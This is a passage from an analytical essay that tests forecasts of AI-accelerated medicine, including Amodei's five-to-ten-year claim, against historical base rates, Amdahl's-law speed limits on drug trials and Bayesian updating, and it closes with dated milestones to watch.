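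As in genomics, the tools are well ahead of the benefits to patients. AI won Olympiad medals and proved theorems years before the forecast dates, but Isomorphic's first trial was delayed and regulators have not yet approved an AI-designed drug. No forecast that AI would improve patients' health by a given date has reached that date yet, so AI can't yet be compared with the record of 0 out of 13.

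AI differs from the earlier programmes in how far ahead of forecasts its tools have been. The genome project finished two and a half years early on a 15-year schedule. The significant discoveries that OpenAI forecast within three years came in the first. Under the 30% rule that Fye and Mullins used, both that forecast and the Olympiad one would count as misses because they were too cautious.

Mathematics also has no equivalent of a clinical trial, in which researchers still have to wait for patients to get better or worse. Once a computer has checked a proof, the theorem is established, and other mathematicians can use it the same day. AI research comes close to this speed, because a company can test a better training method within weeks and use the resulting model to look for the next one. Sequencing machines, by contrast, became much cheaper but did not help to design their successors.

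## How far should these base rates move a forecast about AI?

A base rate is a good guide only if the new case resembles the old ones. The Human Genome Project, gene therapy and nanotechnology gave researchers better tools, but people still had to think of the experiments, run them and interpret the results. Amodei and others expect AI to do that work too. If they are right, the slow pace at which people turned earlier tools into treatments could be a poor guide to the next ten years.

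### Amodei's steps

Amodei writes that people often take him to mean that AI will analyse biologists' data. He means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them by controlling robots or instructing people, and invents new methods. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 depends on five steps:

1. A few broad tools drive biology. He guesses that scientists make about one major discovery of this kind a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. His examples include CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T cells.
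2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries would come at least ten times as often.
3. Most of them do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.
4. Drugs that work very well pass through trials quickly, in about a year from start to finish.
5. Doctors generally use a good medicine once it exists.

He does not go beyond tenfold because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. He is "very skeptical" that a hundred years of progress could fit into one.

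### The steps against the record

The earlier programmes support the idea that broad tools matter, but they also show how long such tools take to help patients. An Israeli group described the first CAR design in 1989, and the FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy 28 years later, in 2017. Mice first made a protein from injected mRNA in 1990, 30 years before the COVID-19 vaccines. CRISPR was the quickest, at 11 years. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could aim it at any stretch of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Amodei chose these tools because they succeeded. His list also includes genome sequencing, and McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, that "our ability to read DNA has outstripped our ability to understand DNA".

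Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that talent is scarce. The same few people often make several major discoveries. Many discoveries could have come years earlier, as with CRISPR, which biologists had known of in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. And the successful projects were often small and unfashionable. Gene therapy fits this description, since Alain Fischer's team in Paris had the first convincing success by choosing a disease that even a poor vector could treat.

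But neglected ideas are easy to recognize after they have worked, and nobody has counted the ideas that scientists were right to neglect. Of 101 technologies that leading journals had called highly promising, only one came into wide use within about 20 years. Adding researchers has also tended to keep progress steady rather than speed it up. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Amodei could answer that those were ordinary researchers, while he is writing about millions of exceptional ones, which no earlier programme has tested.

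Working in parallel helps less when every project lacks the same thing. The NIH had approved 106 gene therapy trials by June 1995, and none had proved that the treatment helped patients, largely because all of them relied on weak vectors. Hundreds of cancer nanoparticles also shared a problem, because they ended up in the liver. The COVID-19 vaccines are the better precedent for Amodei's forecast, since several companies succeeded at once after others had solved the shared problems.

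Imatinib and the COVID-19 vaccines support the claim about quick trials, but even most strikingly effective drugs have taken longer than a year. The trial behind Zolgensma had only 15 babies, whose disease usually kills a child or leaves them on a ventilator by the age of two. It began in 2014, but the FDA did not approve the treatment until 2019. The argument also assumes that AI will find drugs that work this well, which is much of what the forecast is meant to establish.

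Prevention is harder to speed up, and Amodei's list includes a 95% fall in new cancers. Suppose a pill prevents 95% of cases of a cancer that 1% of people develop within five years. By the rule of thumb for trial size, a trial would need about 930 people per group, followed for five years. With about 4,650 per group, it could give an answer in one year if the pill worked at once. But a pill that stops tumours from starting would not show its effect that soon, because the cancers found in the first year would have begun growing long before.

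The record on use is mixed. Only about half of the drugs in one sample appeared even once among the 3,000 top sellers within ten years. The vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer is both excellent and widely used. England began offering it to schoolgirls in 2008, and researchers reported in 2021 that cervical cancer was 87% less common among women who had been offered it at 12 or 13. But older women, who did not get it as girls, still develop the disease, so the national rate will take decades to fall as far.

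### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion by counting researchers instead of discoveries. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort about 25-fold. The computing power that AI companies use to run models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. Once AI's total effort matches that of people, the combined effort should grow at roughly AI's rate.

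In their model, progress would rise by much less than effort, because researchers use up the easy ideas first and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. A century of progress in a decade would therefore need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or roughly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over ten years. They raise the requirement from 600 times to 10,000 times to allow for experiments and equipment, and conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

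Their century is an average over all of science. They write that it could come even with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced far enough. They name drug development among the slower areas. Someone can therefore accept their argument and still reject a forecast about cancer. AI has so far proved famous theorems, but no AI-designed drug has been fully approved, which fits their account well.

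The allowance for experiments is the weakest part. Asking for more than ten times as much thought only helps if thought can make up for experiments that nobody has run. Forethought replies that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments, reuse old data, simulate what people now test, and make it worthwhile to build more laboratories and robots.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that thought can replace experiments. It has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, a task that would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. No comparable collection shows what thousands of different drugs do in patients, and companies often keep the results of their failures private.

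McCarty expects simulation to help biology eventually and hopes to see a computer model of a whole cell in his lifetime, but he thinks the experiments have to come first. Biologists cannot yet reliably predict whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will work in the bacterium *E. coli*, and nobody knows the purpose of hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the non-profit research organization FutureHouse, on a project that failed for six months before his team found that a rubber gasket was leaking a chemical into the cells. McCarty's remedies include cheaper DNA and faster-growing microbes. The price of made-to-order DNA fell about 200-fold after 2000 but has not fallen since 2020.

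*Riffing on Machines of Loving Grace*, a more sympathetic reply to Amodei, describes molecular design and experiment planning as the parts of biology most ready to speed up. Both come early in the development of a medicine.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposite case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They argue that new methods can improve fast, but companies then have to turn them into products, and people and institutions have to change how they work, as factory owners did with electricity.

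Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One American company sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Learning is also slow in these areas. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of practice put people at risk. Drug testing has the same problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people.

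Kapoor and Narayanan's argument does not depend on AI being weak. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because the limits they describe lie outside the AI itself. In May 2026 they accepted, in the same newsletter, the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Their view is robust but harder to test, because no advance in mathematics or programming counts against it, though a fall in the time it takes to develop a drug would.

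They go further in *Could AI slow science?*, which questions whether AI will speed up science at all. They compare today's expectations with those of the Catholic Church, which welcomed the printing press as a way to strengthen its authority. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, accepts that test scores can mislead and that people adopt technology slowly in dangerous fields. But it objects that the original essay uses these points to play down how much change AI will bring.

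Amodei agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about more than the titles suggest. He lists the speed of the physical world, missing data and the law among the limits on intelligence, and *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes him as saying of biology that "there's a finite rate at which these changes can happen". He expects AI to find ways around the limits, for instance by making better animal and cell models and helping to reform trials. He expects this to take five to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades.

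### The speed limit

A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law after the engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much the slow parts matter. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work s times, and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 40% of the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.6. Even if that 40% took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. To make the whole job ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly, about 91% of it a hundred times as fast, or all of it ten times as fast. In a chip-design example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), making a fifth of the work 20 times as fast speeds up the project by less than a quarter.

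Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, applied the same idea to a three-year laboratory project. They assumed 24 months of reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work, 3 of which could not be shortened because cells and animals grow at their own pace. If future AI did the desk work 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. If none of the 12 laboratory months could be shortened, it would take 12.2 months, a threefold speedup.

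Their speed-ups come from 20 figures in 16 publications, many of them for single tasks in favourable conditions. They assume that current AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, which gives an overall speed-up of 1.8. Eight senior biomedical researchers reviewed the larger figures, and seven thought the figure for running experiments was too high. One noted that taking blood from 200 people "simply" takes a certain amount of time. Eight is a small sample, and the calculation deliberately leaves out the possibility that simulations will replace experiments, which both Amodei and Forethought raise.

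Getting from a new target to an approved medicine takes about 15.5 years, of which discovery takes only 4.5 (29%). The table applies the formula to this path, assuming that four of the ten years of trials and approval are spent recruiting patients.

| What AI speeds up | Years from target to medicine | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5 | 1 |
| Discovery, tenfold | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Discovery, tenfold, and recruitment, twofold | 9.5 | 1.6 |
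| Discovery, tenfold, and everything after it, twofold | 6 | 2.6 |
| Everything, tenfold | 1.6 | 10 |

Faster trial recruitment is a realistic hope. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI that searches health records for patients who fit a trial, and models that predict which drugs will fail. In the fourth row, a typical new medicine would arrive within Amodei's window, but companies and regulators would have to halve the time trials take, which has not fallen in recent years. The pace in the last row is close to that of the COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers began with most of the discovery done.

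The formula assumes that each piece of work waits for the one before it, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose, using Amodei's figures, that major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often. If the other half continues alongside them at its old pace, the speed-up is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times, so ten years would bring 55 years of progress. If every discovery has to pass through slow work before it counts, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times, and ten years would bring 18. Publishing a new laboratory method is closer to the first case, and treating a patient to the second.

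### More drugs, the same wait

Running many projects at once changes the amount of progress but doesn't shorten the wait for each result. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models people working with AI, cites both Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law of 1988. John Gustafson pointed out that people with more computing power tend to take on larger jobs rather than finish the old ones sooner.

Suppose AI made drug discovery ten times as fast and ten times as productive on 1 January 2027, and that trials expanded to keep up but still took as long as they do now. The first of the new drugs would reach patients around mid-2038. Until then, American approvals would continue at around 56 a year, since almost all the drugs that would be approved by then are already in trials or animal tests. After that, approvals could rise to about 560 a year, so a forecast of a revolution by 2036 would be wrong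 but one by 2040 would be right.

Running ten times as many cancer trials would be hard because it would take about 70% of American cancer patients. Only about 7% now take part in a treatment trial. Trials of very effective drugs need fewer people, and dropping weak drugs earlier would also reduce the number needed. Without more effective drugs or earlier rejection of weak ones, there might be too few patients to test all the good candidates.

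### Combining the base rates with the evidence about AI

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with new evidence. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. To get the new odds, the forecaster multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. The forecaster then divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to turn them back into a probability.

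The trials of AI-discovered drugs are an example of such a ratio. Four of the first ten drugs succeeded in Phase II. If the true success rate were 40%, that result would be 1.4 times as likely as at the industry's usual 28%, so the ten drugs are weak evidence that AI has improved the odds. Twenty successes in 50 would be 5.3 times as likely at 40%, which is much stronger evidence even though the share is the same.

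Most evidence about AI lacks such exact numbers, so the multipliers in the next table are guesses, one cautious and one generous. The results illustrate the method and are not reliable forecasts.

| Claim | Base rate | Cautious multiplier | Result | Generous multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, OpenAI's agents complete at least half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its staff give them | 65% | 2 | 79% | 6 | 92% |
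| By the end of 2031, the FDA fully approves a drug whose target and molecule AI both chose | 38% | 1 | 38% | 3 | 65% |
| By November 2036, new cancer cases and cancer deaths in the United States are 95% lower, adjusted for age | 15% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.6 | 10% |

The first claim is a tool milestone, and such milestones have a base rate of 60% to 70% in the earlier record. The agents' share of completed tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. If the claim is true, there might be a 90% chance of seeing a rise like that by now. If it is false, the chance might be 45% on a cautious view, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, or 15% on a generous one. Dividing 90% by each of these gives the multipliers of 2 and 6.

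For the drug claim, the cautious multiplier is 1 because the good Phase I results support the claim and the delay at Isomorphic Labs counts against it. The generous multiplier gives more weight to the trial of rentosertib, the lung drug for which AI helped to choose the target and design the molecule. If its next trial is a Phase III, the drug has a 51% chance of approval at usual success rates (0.55 × 0.92), though perhaps not by 2031.

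The base rate is as uncertain as the multiplier. The 38% pools all the availability and market claims. One of the eight forecasts of sales and new drugs came true on time. For those forecasts alone, the rule of succession gives a base rate of 20%, and the results become 20% and 43%. Five of the eight forecasts of services, approvals and laws came true on time, which gives a base rate of 60% and results of 60% and 82%.

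AI's progress in research and the current state of medicine both bear on the cancer claim. AI's progress might be no more likely if the claim is true than if it is false (cautious), or three times as likely (generous). If drugs were going to remove 95% of cancer by 2036, many of them should already be in trials at the usual pace of development, but nobody has reported drugs anywhere near that strong. That absence might be a twentieth as likely if the claim is true (cautious), or a fifth as likely for someone who expects much shorter trials (generous). Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.05 (cautious) and 0.6 (generous), assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true.

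Even an estimate of 1% to 10% may be too high. The 15% base rate comes from 13 bold health forecasts, none of which was for a change this large. The two goals of conquering cancer, by 1976 and by 2015, both failed.

Listing the steps a forecast requires is a useful way to check it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI can do most of a biologist's work by the end of 2028, a 40% chance that it then finds very effective treatments or vaccines for nearly all common cancers by 2031, a 40% chance that these pass their trials by 2033, and a 20% chance that enough people then use them for cases and deaths to fall by 95% in time. The chance of all four is about 2%. Reaching 10% would take an average of about 56% at each step.

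A forecast of a tool milestone therefore depends mostly on evidence about AI, while a forecast of a cure depends mostly on how much time is left before the deadline. A health forecast for 2045 would allow nine more years for trials and clinical use, so the argument from today's empty pipeline would hardly apply to it.

### Signs to watch

Events over the next five years or so should change these estimates. Those in the slow stages will be the most informative, because forecasters on both sides already expect AI to keep improving at mathematics and programming.

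| Date | What to look for | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Isomorphic Labs gives its first drug to a volunteer | A second missed deadline lowers the drug estimate a little. A start hardly raises it, since Phase I mainly tests safety. |
| Early 2027 | The FDA decides on zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill designed partly with machine learning | Approval shows that such a drug can pass every stage. It does not settle the claim in the table, because AI did not choose the target. |
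| 1 July 2027 | AI can do essentially all the remote work of most scientific laboratories, one of Redwood Research's tests for powerful AI | If so, Amodei's clock has started, and the generous multipliers deserve more weight. If not, his window moves later. |
| End of 2028 | Phase II results for about 50 AI-discovered drugs | Twenty successes multiply the odds of a 40% success rate, as against 28%, by about five. Fourteen divide them by about five. |
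| End of 2028 | A computer model predicts drug effects in unfamiliar human cells well enough for companies to drop a round of tests | This would be the best evidence that thought can replace experiments, and should raise every health estimate. |
| Early 2029 | Time to recruit patients for a trial, 16.3 months in 2025 | Below ten months, the fourth row of the speed-limit table becomes plausible. No change supports Narayanan and Kapoor. |
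| End of 2031 | Approval of a drug whose target and molecule AI both chose | This settles the drug claim. |
| January 2032 | American cancer death rates up to 2029, in the American Cancer Society's yearly report | A fall of 6% a year would be three times the old pace. If it is still 2%, rates would have to fall by about 34% in each of the next seven years to be 95% lower by 2036. |
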